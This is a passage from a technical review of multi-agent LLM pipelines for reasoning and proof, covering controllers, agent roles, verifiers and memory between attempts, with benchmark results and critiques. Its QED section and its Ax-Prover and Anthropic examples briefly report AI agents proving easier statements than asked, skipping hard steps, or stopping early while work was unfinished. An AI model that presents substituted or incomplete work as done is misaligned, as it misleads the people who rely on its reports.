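Their workflow also contains the benchmark's rules as code, which the other systems lacked. To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of control, they put the same rules into the other systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The workflow scored 37.2, and the best of the others, Google's planner, scored 24.5. This is a useful test, and it supports their point that a model can be given a rule and still break it. But the scores are puzzling, because they define the score as the average share of constraints satisfied, which was about 71 percent for their system and 62 percent for ReAct in the main results, compared with 37.2 and 17.0 here. The comparison also still mixes control of the steps with code that filters out invalid choices, which a model orchestrator could use as a tool.

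The advantage was smaller on two other benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores that break down into a few standard patterns, the workflow completed 97.0 percent of 134 tasks. ReAct completed 91.0 percent, and Reflexion completed 95.5 percent with up to three trials. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the workflow solved 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct solved 13.

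*AgentLoop* (2026) reports an even larger effect from removing explicit control. Its controller tracks which pieces of information a request still lacks. Without this control, accuracy on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, fell from about 0.94 to 0.61, and the average run grew from 3.4 rounds to 7.4. The same change also removed a quality check and a final recheck of the answer, so the drop can't be attributed to control alone.

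*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) uses fixed control but has no model-orchestrator baseline, so it does not isolate the effect of the controller. One model splits each question into three sub-questions, fixed rules send these to three different models, and a merging model combines their analyses. On 300 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, ORCH scored 81.3 percent, compared with 76.7 for the best single model and 74.0 for a majority vote of the three. It cost about three times as much as the vote. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ORCH scored 94.0 percent and the best single model 44.0. But the single models took about a second per question, so they probably answered with little or no written reasoning, while ORCH's agents wrote long analyses.

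ORCH tested only one change to control, which was to use a running record of past performance to choose which model splits and which merges. This raised the MMLU score to 82.0 percent and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, from 73.3 to 75.3 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant, and keeping the record requires knowing which past answers were correct.

### Open-ended work

The clearest results for program control come from tasks whose stages are known in advance and whose results a machine can test. Lwin and Kumar warn that such tasks may make a fixed program look better than it would elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues found that both the workflow and ReAct failed on some ScienceWorld tasks, such as those on plant growth and genetics, which require discoveries that no fixed procedure can anticipate.

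Research on machine-learning models is closer to open-ended reasoning, because nobody knows beforehand which idea will work, although a program can measure the outcome. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had a model decide after each round of experiments whether to refine the best solution, extend it, start afresh or stop. The model did better when it could read more of the earlier results. They didn't replace the model with a fixed rule, although several of the rival systems they describe use one. They cite one earlier direct comparison, in which a language model did worse at a simple two-way choice than a bandit algorithm, a standard statistical rule for choosing between options by their past results.

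None of these experiments covers written mathematical proof, where the controller has to choose which lemma to try next and no program can check the result. A fixed program might save as many tokens on such proofs as it did with COBOL, or it might use them on attempts that a model acting as controller would have abandoned.

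## What does giving agents separate roles change?

Unlike ATLAS, most pipelines divide the work among several agents, whose roles can differ in at least four ways: persona, access to information, permissions, and underlying model. In the running example, the verifier's prompt might tell it to act as a strict referee. Unlike the prover, it sees the proof but not the notes on earlier attempts. It can return a verdict but cannot edit the proof, and the designer could run it on a different model. Each of these can change independently, but many experiments change several at once.

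### Personas

A persona is the easiest kind of role to add, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, prediction tasks on five datasets and changed only how they set up its role. For classification, they report F1, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that were right with the share of true cases it found. On the WiFi dataset, F1 was 37.3 out of 100 both with no role and when the prompt called the model a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer. The titles made almost no difference on the other datasets either.

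Adding an expert's procedure for the task to the prompt, without any job title, raised F1 from 41.9 to 96.0 on the Yelp dataset and from 65.3 to 94.6 on the Volkert dataset. Orogat and colleagues classify the procedure as a kind of role, but a single agent could follow the same instructions.

Personas can also make answers worse. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested 12 personas on six models. Every version of the expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers out of ten, long expert personas raised information-extraction scores by 0.65 but lowered coding scores by the same amount and maths scores by 0.10. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), which covers 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles, also finds that the benefit depends on the question. A plain prompt did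 better on questions that asked for an explanation in finance, law, science or technology.

These experiments tested prompts rather than teams. In a team, a persona can also affect how an agent uses the actions available to it. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, found that role prompts in a team of planner, executor and reviewer did not improve the first answer but made the reviewer reluctant to submit an answer.

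### Different views of the information

A clearer reason to give a verifier its own context is that a verifier that has read the prover's reasoning may accept a step because the reasoning made it look natural. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 deliberately inserted errors. A model reviewed each piece either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh one.

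The fresh session scored an F1 of 28.6 percent for finding the errors, statistically significantly higher than the 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session. Its leads over a single review in the original session (27.1 percent) and a separate reviewer given background on the work (23.8 percent) were not statistically significant. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over both, but that result came from the first of three runs. Reviewing in a fresh session therefore worked better than reviewing twice in the original one, but the evidence that it beats a single self-review is weak.

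### Different permissions and tools

*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The prover can edit files, search Lean's library of theorems and compile its work. The verifier can only read the file and compile it, and it accepts the proof if there are no errors or gaps.

Breen and colleagues use a separate verifier, even though the prover can run the same check, because the prover sometimes runs out of steps or stops early with errors still in the proof. The verifier therefore has to be independent of the prover but needs no special insight. Its acceptance rule is mechanical, so an ordinary program could apply it.

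With Claude Sonnet 4, the system proved 64 of 100 abstract algebra problems, while the same model on its own proved 8. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate roles, because the model on its own had one try and no access to Lean's tools, while the system could make up to 200 model calls and use the compiler's errors as it worked.

Cao and colleagues use permissions to keep one agent's mistakes from spreading to the others. Each agent in their mathematics system can write only in its own directory, so a later agent cannot alter an earlier agent's files. A result reaches other agents only after it passes validation and the orchestrator approves it. They don't compare this design with a shared workspace.

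*PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from public data, with separate agents to clarify the question, find data, analyse it and write the report. The experiment removed one agent at a time and left the orchestrator to do the missing agent's work. Language models then compared the resulting reports with the full system's reports on 50 questions. Across five models, the versions without the analysis agent lost 76 to 100 percent of comparisons, and those without the data-finding agent lost 79.5 to 98 percent. This is evidence that the specialists' work was useful. But removing an agent also removes its instructions and its share of the computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent with all the instructions and the same total computation would have done as well.

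### Different models

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tests different reviewers with the same solver. The solver, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 52 of 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each answer, and the solver could revise each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Final score |
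|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The solver's own model | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 52 |

As the critic, the solver's own model caught the most errors, but it also rejected a third of the right answers. This did little damage only because the solver usually kept its answer. It changed three right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, changed no final answers as the critic and doubled the number of tokens used.

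Review by gpt-oss-20b gained 12 problems and lost none, which is very unlikely to be chance, but its lead over self-review, 64 to 58, could easily be chance. The two reviewers differ in ability as well as origin, so the experiment cannot show that a model from another company is better because it misses different errors. Of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, 16 percent were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which may have made it look more careful than it was.

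Training can make agents differ much more than prompting does. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for different jobs on the same team. The team succeeded 96 percent of the time on a path-planning task, but only 6 percent when the copies swapped jobs, which shows that they had specialized. Most reasoning pipelines, however, use general models and create roles only through prompts, contexts and tools.

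### QED's agents and the failures behind them

QED, a proof system by An and colleagues, is a good case for studying roles because its designers tied each part to a failure they had seen. They ran coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on research-level proofs and identified seven recurring failures.

| What went wrong | QED's answer |
|---|---|
| A verifier that shared the prover's context accepted circular arguments | The verifier runs separately and sees only the problem and the finished proof |
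| Models invented theorems or misquoted real ones | The prover states each cited theorem exactly, and a verifier checks the source |
| Models wrote out easy steps in full and skipped the hard ones | The prover must tag each hard original step and give every detail of it |
| Models abandoned a plan at the first difficulty | One agent plans, another proves, and a third decides whether the plan should change |
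| A verifier with too many things to check missed serious faults | Verification has two stages with separate agents |
| Models proved an easier statement than the one they were given | A verifier compares the two statements word by word |
| A single model's blind spots limited the system | Several models can write proofs in parallel |

None of these answers is a persona. The first changes what an agent sees, and the last changes the model. The fourth and fifth split a job between agents. The other three add a check or a required format, which a designer could also use with fewer agents.

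For hard problems, QED uses its decomposition mode, with six agents. The decomposer writes a plan that sets out precise intermediate claims, how they depend on each other, and which are hardest. It must also criticise its own plan. The prover writes a complete proof that follows the plan. The structural verifier and the detailed verifier check the proof, and the verdict agent accepts or rejects it based on their reports. After a failure, the regulator diagnoses the cause.

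The regulator then chooses whether to revise the proof, revise the plan or start again. A prover revising its proof receives the old version and the objections, and a decomposer starting again can read the earlier plans and the reasons they failed. This addresses the fourth failure in the table, since a model working alone often changes strategy because of a fixable error.

An and colleagues report retry counts for 13 runs in this mode, all from projects that QED eventually solved. In three runs, the first proof was enough. In five more, QED revised the proof but kept the plan. The other five needed a revised plan, a new one, or both. All three options were therefore useful, but the counts don't show whether the regulator chose better than a fixed rule would have, such as making a new plan after every three failed proofs.

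The structural verifier runs first and checks that the proof addresses the exact problem and covers all of it. For each citation, it checks that the source exists, contains the stated theorem and applies to the case at hand. It also checks that the proof's subgoals fit together, and it applies any extra rules from human experts. If the proof passes all these checks, the detailed verifier goes through it step by step and marks each assertion as pass, fail or uncertain. This order saves money because a proof of the wrong theorem never reaches the detailed verifier, which is more expensive to run.

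### What QED solved

Seven experts or expert groups supplied 18 research projects for which they knew of no published solution. QED solved five, in probability, algebraic geometry, fluid equations and inverse problems, for about $50 to $1,000 each. The experts judged the proofs correct and original, and compared three of them to work in specialist journals.

Two of the five need qualification. The expert behind the algebraic geometry problem already had an unpublished proof, though QED found a different one. In the inverse-problems project, QED's first solution met the stated conditions but was a degenerate case, so the experts tightened the conditions and had QED continue.

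QED's verifier, running on GPT-5.5, checked 214 candidate proofs from all 18 projects and accepted 17. Experts confirmed all 17, which An and colleagues describe as an observed false-positive rate of zero.

Seventeen proofs is a small sample, though. If a share *q* of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, the chance of seeing 17 correct ones in a row would be (1 − *q*)¹⁷, which is 5 percent when *q* is about 0.16. So the result is compatible, at the one-sided 95 percent level, with an error rate of up to about 16 percent among accepted proofs.

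The calculation also assumes that the 17 proofs are independent, and they probably aren't. The retry records list ten separate statements from the fluid-equations project alone. If several of the accepted proofs come from one project and use related arguments, the 17 proofs provide less evidence than 17 unrelated ones would.

A different rate matters for a loop that keeps trying until something passes: the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepts. The record is stronger here. If all 197 rejected proofs were wrong, the verifier accepted none of 197 wrong proofs, which puts the upper bound at about 1.5 percent, again assuming independence. But the paper doesn't report expert review of the rejected proofs, so QED may have rejected some correct ones, and we don't know how many.

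The results don't show which role accounts for QED's success. An and colleagues did not run full ablations, in which each part is removed in turn, because experts would have had to read many more proofs. They report smaller tests on two probability problems, chosen because QED had solved them. GPT-5.5 Pro failed in all ten single-query attempts, five on each problem. Without the citation format, the prover misstated theorems. Without the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem found only in unpublished notes. Without the tags for hard steps, the prover only sketched the harder half of the argument.

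The comparison between QED's two modes comes closest to testing the effect of separate roles. Simple mode has separate provers and verifiers, and decomposition mode adds a decomposer and a regulator. On two problems, simple mode failed because the prover kept changing strategy, while decomposition mode solved both. This is some evidence for separating planning from proving, but the two problems were picked for their success, and the comparison can't separate the decomposer's effect from the regulator's. Simple mode was enough for the inverse-problems project and part of the fluid-equations project.

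The first failure in the table concerns the separation of prover and verifier, but no test merges the two roles. The results also don't support mixing models. In their earliest attempts, An and colleagues used the same model for both roles in separate calls, and it often missed flaws in its own proofs. Yet in each successful run one model family played every role, and the verifier with the clean record mostly checked proofs by the same model. Something other than a second model must have fixed the problem, perhaps the stricter checks or newer models.

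### Agents that step outside their roles

Agents don't always follow the roles a designer gives them. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, measured this with a logic puzzle about four houses, where the solver must work out who lives in each house and each resident's house colour, pet and drink. Three agents held different clues. The first had clues that link two facts, the second had clues about neighbouring houses, and the third had clues that rule something out. The agents couldn't talk to each other. A model orchestrator chose which agent to ask about which unknown, and a shared record stored the remaining possibilities.

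The researchers then replayed every deduction to see whether the agent's own clues supported it. They compared language models in the three roles with logic programs, which can make only the deductions their clues allow.

| Agents | Deductions within the role | Rounds that made progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, clues in ordinary language | 89 percent | 13 of 48 | solved |
| Models, clues in a logic notation | 81 percent | 14 of 40 | solved |
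| Logic programs | 100 percent | 5 of 31 | stalled |

The model agents solved the puzzle, but four times in one run and twelve in the other they ruled out possibilities that their own clues did not exclude. The agents that kept perfectly to their roles got stuck. Osama and colleagues suggest that all-model teams may succeed partly because of such leaks.

However, each step of the solution needs only one agent's clues and what is already on the shared record, so the agents can solve the puzzle without breaking any rules if the orchestrator questions them in a useful order. Instead, the orchestrator kept asking the same agents similar questions after they had nothing new to add. When the researchers added a review of its plans and a symbolic check on its steps, the team with logic programs also solved the puzzle. They don't report trying a simple loop that asks each agent about each of the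 16 unknowns, which would take 48 calls per pass.

The study covers one puzzle and reports mainly single runs, so it shows that role violations happen but not how common they are. They matter more in proofs than in puzzles, because a lucky guess can lead to the right answer in a puzzle, but an unsupported step in a proof is a gap even if the theorem is true.

### Small specialists under one orchestrator

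Separate roles might also save money, since small models might do narrow jobs as well as a large one. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team from Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, in which an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters could call a web searcher, a coder and a file reader. They compared the team with single agents that had the same tools. The scores below are percentages, and in each case the main agent wrote out its reasoning first.

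| System | GAIA (assistant tasks) | GPQA (graduate science) | AIME (competition maths) | MuSiQue (linked facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8B agent with tools | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| 8B orchestrator with 8B specialists | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
| One 32B agent with tools | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |

The small team roughly matched an agent four times its size and solved six more problems on AIME, though AIME has only 60.

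The comparison with the single 8B agent is more informative about specialists. On GAIA and MuSiQue, where questions need web searches or files, the team's advantage was about one point. On AIME and GPQA it was 15 and 13 points, but there the orchestrator hardly used its specialists, making no tool calls on AIME and five on GPQA. Removing the coder raised both scores slightly.

These gains more likely come from the team's structured memory, which stores the orchestrator's first analysis of the question and a short record of each step. Without this memory, the team scored 36.7 on AIME and 50.5 on GPQA, almost the same as an 8B model that reasons without any tools. So on these two benchmarks, the team did better because one model planned first and could keep referring to its plan, rather than because several models shared the work.

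The size of the specialists hardly mattered, but only when the orchestrator reasoned before acting. On GAIA, the 8B orchestrator then scored 23.0 with specialists of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with 8 billion and 23.6 with 32 billion. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits such teams more than execution does. Without that reasoning, the scores were 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3.

The team saved time and tokens because its orchestrator reads a short summary of earlier steps instead of the full history. The 8B team averaged 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 24.8 for the single 8B agent and 34.3 for the single 32B agent, and it used about half as many tokens as the single 8B agent.

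## What can be carried from one attempt to the next?

In Żywot and colleagues' team of agents, the memory lasted only while the agents worked on one question. A pipeline that retries a theorem also needs memory between attempts. The running example keeps one short objection for each failed attempt, but other systems keep whole attempts, lessons, lemmas, scored programs or folders of files.

### Transcripts and short notes

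A full transcript contains everything the prover wrote, including abandoned ideas and tool calls, along with the verifier's report. This makes it long. For example, an attempt might produce 8,000 tokens, while a note about it might take 150.

| What the program keeps | History that attempt 21 reads (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of all 20 attempts | 160,000 |
| The last attempt and a 150-token review | 8,150 |
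| One note per attempt | 3,000 |
| The last three notes | 450 |

Over the first 20 attempts, the provers would read 1.52 million tokens of old transcripts in total, or 28,500 tokens of notes.

A million-token context window has room for 20 transcripts, but recall gets worse as the context fills. Old reasoning can also bias an agent towards the same route, so a prover that has just read 20 failed inductions may well try another. For this reason, the system described in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) discards the model's reasoning, tool logs and failed calls when a session ends.

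A short note, however, loses whatever its writer thought unimportant. Suppose the first attempt at a proof correctly bounds a sum but later divides by zero, and the note records only the division. If the tenth attempt uses a different approach that requires the same bound, the model has to derive it again. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) points out that a compact memory can omit a relation whose value becomes clear only when a question arrives. It proposes keeping the original observations and selecting from them afresh for each question.

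*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a low-overhead way to get some of both. Its agent writes an entry in a file for each episode, and after a reset the prompt contains only a one-line summary of each entry. The agent can open the file to read the rest, but it must judge from the summary whether an entry is worth opening.

Keeping only the last attempt and its review suits repair work, because the next agent can edit the old version instead of starting over. The programming version of Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, does this by giving the model its previous program, the test results and one reflection. The history doesn't grow with each attempt, but the third attempt has no record of why the first one failed. If the first proof divides by zero and the second avoids this by making an unjustified assumption, the third may remove the assumption and bring back the division.

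### Failed plans and written lessons

A list of failed plans covers more attempts in less space. QED gives its planning agent such a list, with reasons, when planning restarts. Anthropic's guide to long scientific tasks recommends that Claude keep a progress file that includes failed approaches, with sample entries such as "Tried using Tsit5 for the perturbation ODE, system is too stiff." The entry also names the replacement, Kvaerno5. Both are numerical methods for differential equations, and a stiff equation forces a method like Tsit5 to take impractically small steps. The reason is worth a few extra tokens because a later session might change the equations so that they are no longer stiff. The entry would then show that Tsit5 deserves another try, whereas a bare "Tsit5 failed" would rule it out.

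In Reflexion, the stored item is a written lesson about what to do differently. Shen, Shen and Yao (2026), in *COMEM*, write the loop as

*y*ₖ ~ *p*( · | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁ )

Here *x* is the problem, *y*ₖ is attempt *k*, and *r*ⱼ is the reflection written after attempt *j* failed. The model samples each attempt from a distribution that depends on the problem and all earlier reflections. To write a new reflection, a model reads the failed attempt, its score and the reflections already stored. Because Reflexion keeps at most three reflections, attempt 6 in practice depends only on *x*, *r*₃, *r*₄ and *r*₅.

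Shinn and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, in which an agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first trial the agent picks up a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also is, then goes to desk 2 and tries to use the lamp there, but nothing happens. The stored reflection is that the agent should have looked for the lamp first, that the lamp is on desk 1, and that it will go there next time. On the second trial the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

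The lesson worked because it included the lamp's location, but its explanation of the earlier failure was wrong. The order of steps cannot have been the problem, because the agent again took the mug before using the lamp. A reflection mixes observed facts with the model's explanation of the failure, and only the facts are reliable.

Shen and colleagues also point out that the model that failed writes the explanation itself, so its reflections tend to repeat the same diagnosis. The loop may reinforce this, since the model writes each new reflection with the earlier ones in its context.

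### Partial results and past cases

A failed attempt may still contain something correct. In a formal language such as Lean, a program can save the statement and proof of every lemma that the proof checker accepts, so that later attempts can cite it. As *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains, acceptance establishes the lemma exactly as stated, given the system's axioms and a fixed version of its library, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician intended. A lemma in ordinary prose is supported only by a verifier's judgment, and a false one can invalidate every later proof that cites it.

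Once a library holds hundreds of items, the program has to choose which ones to show the model. A common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program embeds the current problem and fetches the items whose lists are closest. However, an item can be worded like the problem without being useful. For example, "every convergent sequence is bounded" is true, but "every bounded sequence is convergent" uses the same words and is false.

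CoMem, Shen and colleagues' system, stores past cases instead of lemmas. The model makes up to three attempts at each training task. If a later attempt succeeds, CoMem stores the failed attempt, the reflection and the repaired solution in one bank. If all three fail, it stores the last attempt and its reflection in a separate bank. It stores nothing for tasks solved on the first attempt because they contain no correction.

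For a new task, CoMem samples one similar case from each bank. A model trained for this reads the pair and writes hypotheses about how an attempt at the new task might fail. The solver sees the hypotheses but not the old cases, and gets a different set on each attempt. It can therefore be warned before its first failure, and its later attempts don't depend only on its own explanations.

Part of this memory is stored in the trained model's parameters, where nobody can read or delete individual items. Shen and colleagues call this parametric memory, as opposed to retrieved memory, which the program looks up. They combine the two because a trained model on its own tends towards generic advice, while retrieval can find only what the memory bank contains.

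### Scored populations of programs

When a program can grade every attempt, the memory can be a population of scored attempts. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, works this way. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to search for large cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a set of points in an *n*-dimensional grid, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, such that no three points lie on a line.

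The stored item is a short function that gives each point a priority. A fixed outer program adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the function's score is the size of the finished set. A function that builds sets of 20, 45 and 112 points in dimensions four, five and six has the signature (20, 45, 112).

The database divides the functions into groups called islands and puts functions with the same signature in the same cluster. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, favouring clusters with high scores and, within a cluster, shorter functions. The chance of choosing cluster *i* is proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*), where *s*ᵢ is its score and *T* is a temperature. If one cluster scores higher than another by *T*, the database is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. *T* falls as the island fills, which strengthens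 the preference for high-scoring clusters, and then resets to its starting value.

The prompt shows the two functions in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and ends with the header of version 2 for the model to complete. The program stores the result on the same island. Every four hours, it replaces searches that have got stuck by erasing the worse half of the islands and restarting each erased island from the best function of a surviving one.

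AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, stores whole files of code and gives the model more context. An example prompt in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) contains an earlier image classifier with an accuracy of 0.796, the current one with an accuracy of 0.862, and an instruction to edit the current one. With more context and stronger models, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples instead of the millions FunSearch needed.

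AlphaEvolve's database also draws on a method called MAP-Elites. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes its own version, in which each island has a grid that sorts programs by length and by how much they differ from the rest. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores strictly higher than the one already there. A program scoring 0.52 can therefore enter an empty cell, while one scoring 0.60 can't replace a program scoring 0.61. This keeps unusual programs available as starting points.

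FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output, so its population keeps no record of these failures and the model can write the same broken function again. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) stores a summary and ideas for improvement with each program's score.

Proofs do not fit this form well. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof finely enough. Cap sets can be compared by size, so one with 500 points is better than one with 490, but a proof with one gap may need only one more line or may be impossible to repair.

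### Files for the next session

Coding agents often use a folder as memory. For a proof, the folder might hold the theorem, the current draft, the established lemmas and a progress file. Version-control software such as Git adds a history, so an agent in the next session can check what changed and restore an earlier draft.

In its work on long-running applications, Anthropic describes two ways to continue when an agent's context fills up. Compaction summarises the earlier conversation in place and lets the same agent carry on. A context reset starts a fresh agent with a handoff file that must contain the current state and the next steps. The need for resets can depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed them because it tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and relied on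 compaction.

### Who writes an item, and what the store admits

Either the program or a model can write to memory. A program can record scores, test results and token counts exactly. In the running example, the program also copies the verifier's objection, which is only as reliable as the verifier. In Reflexion, a model reads the failed attempt and writes its own account, which can contain more detail but also more made-up content.

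The store then needs a rule for what to admit. The running example admits every objection, and FunSearch admits every valid program. The instructions in *Uni-Mem* (2026) require its memory agent to search the memory and read the results in an earlier response before it can create, change or delete an item, which gives it a chance to notice duplicates and contradictions.

**Learned gates.** A system can also learn what to admit. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning What to Retain*, train a small router that chooses, at each step, which role acts, which language model fills it, what it reads, whether the memory keeps its output, and whether to stop. For a new reasoning step, the write gate computes

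ω = λ · (similarity to the current state) − (1 − λ) · (similarity to the closest stored step)

The current state summarises the question and the memory so far. λ is a number between 0 and 1 set during training. The system keeps the step with probability 1/(1 + e^−ω).

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the new step has a relevance of 0.8. If its similarity to the closest stored step is 0.9, ω is −0.05 and the chance of keeping it is 49 percent. If that similarity is only 0.1, ω is 0.35 and the chance is 59 percent, so the gate only mildly favors novel steps. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so ω does too, and the formula as printed keeps every probability between 27 and 73 percent. Unless the software rescales the score, the gate will often store repeats and drop novel steps.

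A separate read gate compares each stored record with the question and with the role and model about to act, then includes the record with a probability that rises with the match. A critic and a programmer can therefore receive different records, and an agent may receive none. By contrast, when a system passes on the full history, every agent reads every earlier step.

To train the router, Rajib and colleagues run it several times on each question. Each run scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for its cost. Training then makes every choice in a run more likely if the run scored above average, and less likely if it scored below. Because a useless write in a successful run gets the same credit as a useful one, training can only distinguish them over many runs. The method needs questions whose answers a program can check.

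This memory lasts for one run on one question. A designer could apply the same gates between attempts, but the second half of the formula would then penalize a failure for resembling an earlier one, even though two similar failures are better evidence of a dead end than one.

**Admission calibrated on held-out data.** *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for competitive programming, where a program must pass hidden tests. The system has one rule for admitting answers and another for admitting memory items, and only the rule for answers has a calibrated error rate.

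To decide on answers, the system accepts programs whose risk score, ρ · e^−I, is below a threshold. Here ρ is an upper estimate of the chance that a program is wrong after earlier checks, and e^−I is an upper estimate of the chance that a wrong program passes the final checks. If ρ is 0.4 and e^−I is 0.2, the risk score is 0.08.

The designers set the threshold by running the system on held-out problems and counting, for each candidate threshold, how many programs it would accept and how many of those fail the hidden tests. They then compute an upper confidence limit on each error rate and choose the loosest threshold whose limit is below a target, such as 10 percent. If 2 of 100 accepted programs are wrong, the 95 percent limit is about 6.2 percent, so the threshold qualifies. If 6 are wrong, the limit is about 11.5 percent, so the threshold fails even though the observed error rate is only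 6 percent. CP-Agent uses a confidence level above 95 percent because its guarantee has to cover several tries and several versions of the system at once.

The experiments had only one candidate threshold, and the gate always required a program to pass the public tests and some generated ones. Calibration therefore measured how often this fixed rule went wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new problems resemble the held-out ones. Wang and colleagues calibrated on 166 problems from the first quarter of 2025 and tested on 167 from the second, so a change in the contests between the quarters would weaken the guarantee.

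The memory rule stores only triplets: a failed program, the evidence of its failure, and a later program for the same problem that passed. This excludes lessons from failures that were never fixed. The later program only has to pass tests the agent can see, so a stored fix may still fail hidden ones. A language model then rejects entries that duplicate existing ones, and each section of the memory has a fixed capacity.

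Wang and colleagues use held-out data to decide whether to include the memory as a whole, but not to test individual items in it. They define five versions of the system in advance, only one of which uses memory, and select the version with the highest guaranteed lower bound on the probability of solving a problem before accepting a wrong program. With one try, this bound is the lower limit on the success rate minus the upper limit on the false-acceptance rate.

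### Keys and readers

The key under which a program stores an item determines when the program retrieves it. The running example needs no key because every prover reads every note. CoMem uses the similarity of task statements, and FunSearch uses the island and the score signature. CP-Agent sorts its lessons on algorithms into eight categories with 68 narrower tags. A model labels each new problem, and the program fetches five lessons from the matching group, so a wrong label brings the wrong lessons. Every prompt also includes ten general debugging lessons, whatever the label.

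In a formal proof, a program can store each dead end under the exact proof state where it occurred. A proof state lists the goals still to prove and the facts available. An exact lookup never returns a note about a different state, but it misses an equivalent state that differs only in the order of its facts, unless the program first puts states into a standard form.

The designer also chooses the readers, which in the running example means the prover but not the verifier.

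### Correcting and deleting

Reflexion deletes its oldest reflection first, however useful it was, so the agent can repeat its first mistake. CP-Agent instead keeps a representative selection when a section is full.

LightMem, a memory system whose instructions appear in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), has a model compare an old item with newer related ones. If they describe the same fact and the newer ones add detail, the model updates the old item. If they conflict, it deletes the old item, and if they are unrelated, it does nothing. Trusting the newer item makes sense for a user's address, which can change, but not for a theorem, which can't. If a verifier rejects a step on attempt 4 and accepts the same step on attempt 9, being later doesn't make the second verdict more likely to be right.

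*Is this machine playing?* avoids part of this problem by separating events from beliefs. Its agent may add to the file of past episodes but not rewrite it. A second file holds general knowledge, and the agent is instructed to promote a claim once it is verified and delete it if it is disproven. The agent can therefore delete a wrong belief and still keep the record of how it arose.

Deleting a memory takes more than removing one entry, because models write new memories from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation in one test. Removing the original message leaves the derived memories in place, and one widely used memory tool also writes the old text of a deleted item into its history table. In a proof pipeline, a false lemma may already have entered a summary, a plan and two later lemmas by the time a verifier catches it. To remove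 the lemma and everything derived from it, the program needs a record of which items each new item came from.

### One problem or many

Notes for one problem can be very specific, such as "*a* − *b* may be zero in the second case". That note would not help with another theorem, which would need a more general lesson such as "check every denominator". CP-Agent and CoMem keep general lessons or whole cases because their memories serve many problems.

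A memory shared between problems also complicates testing. If it keeps growing during a test, an agent working on problem 50 reads lessons from problems 1 to 49, and the results depend on the order of the problems. Wang and colleagues prevent this by building the memory from 387 older problems and freezing it before calibration. New lessons go into a log that no agent reads during the test. CoMem instead keeps adding solutions during the test and shows them to the solver when the solver retries unsolved tasks. Shen and colleagues gave one of the rival systems the same kind of growing bank, so that any difference from that system's results would come from the hypotheses.

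## Does remembering earlier attempts help?

A fair test of memory gives two pipelines the same number of attempts and lets only one keep notes from earlier attempts. Researchers often instead compare a pipeline that keeps notes with a model that answers once. The pipeline usually does better, but it also gets more attempts, and extra attempts help even without notes.

### Memory against fresh attempts

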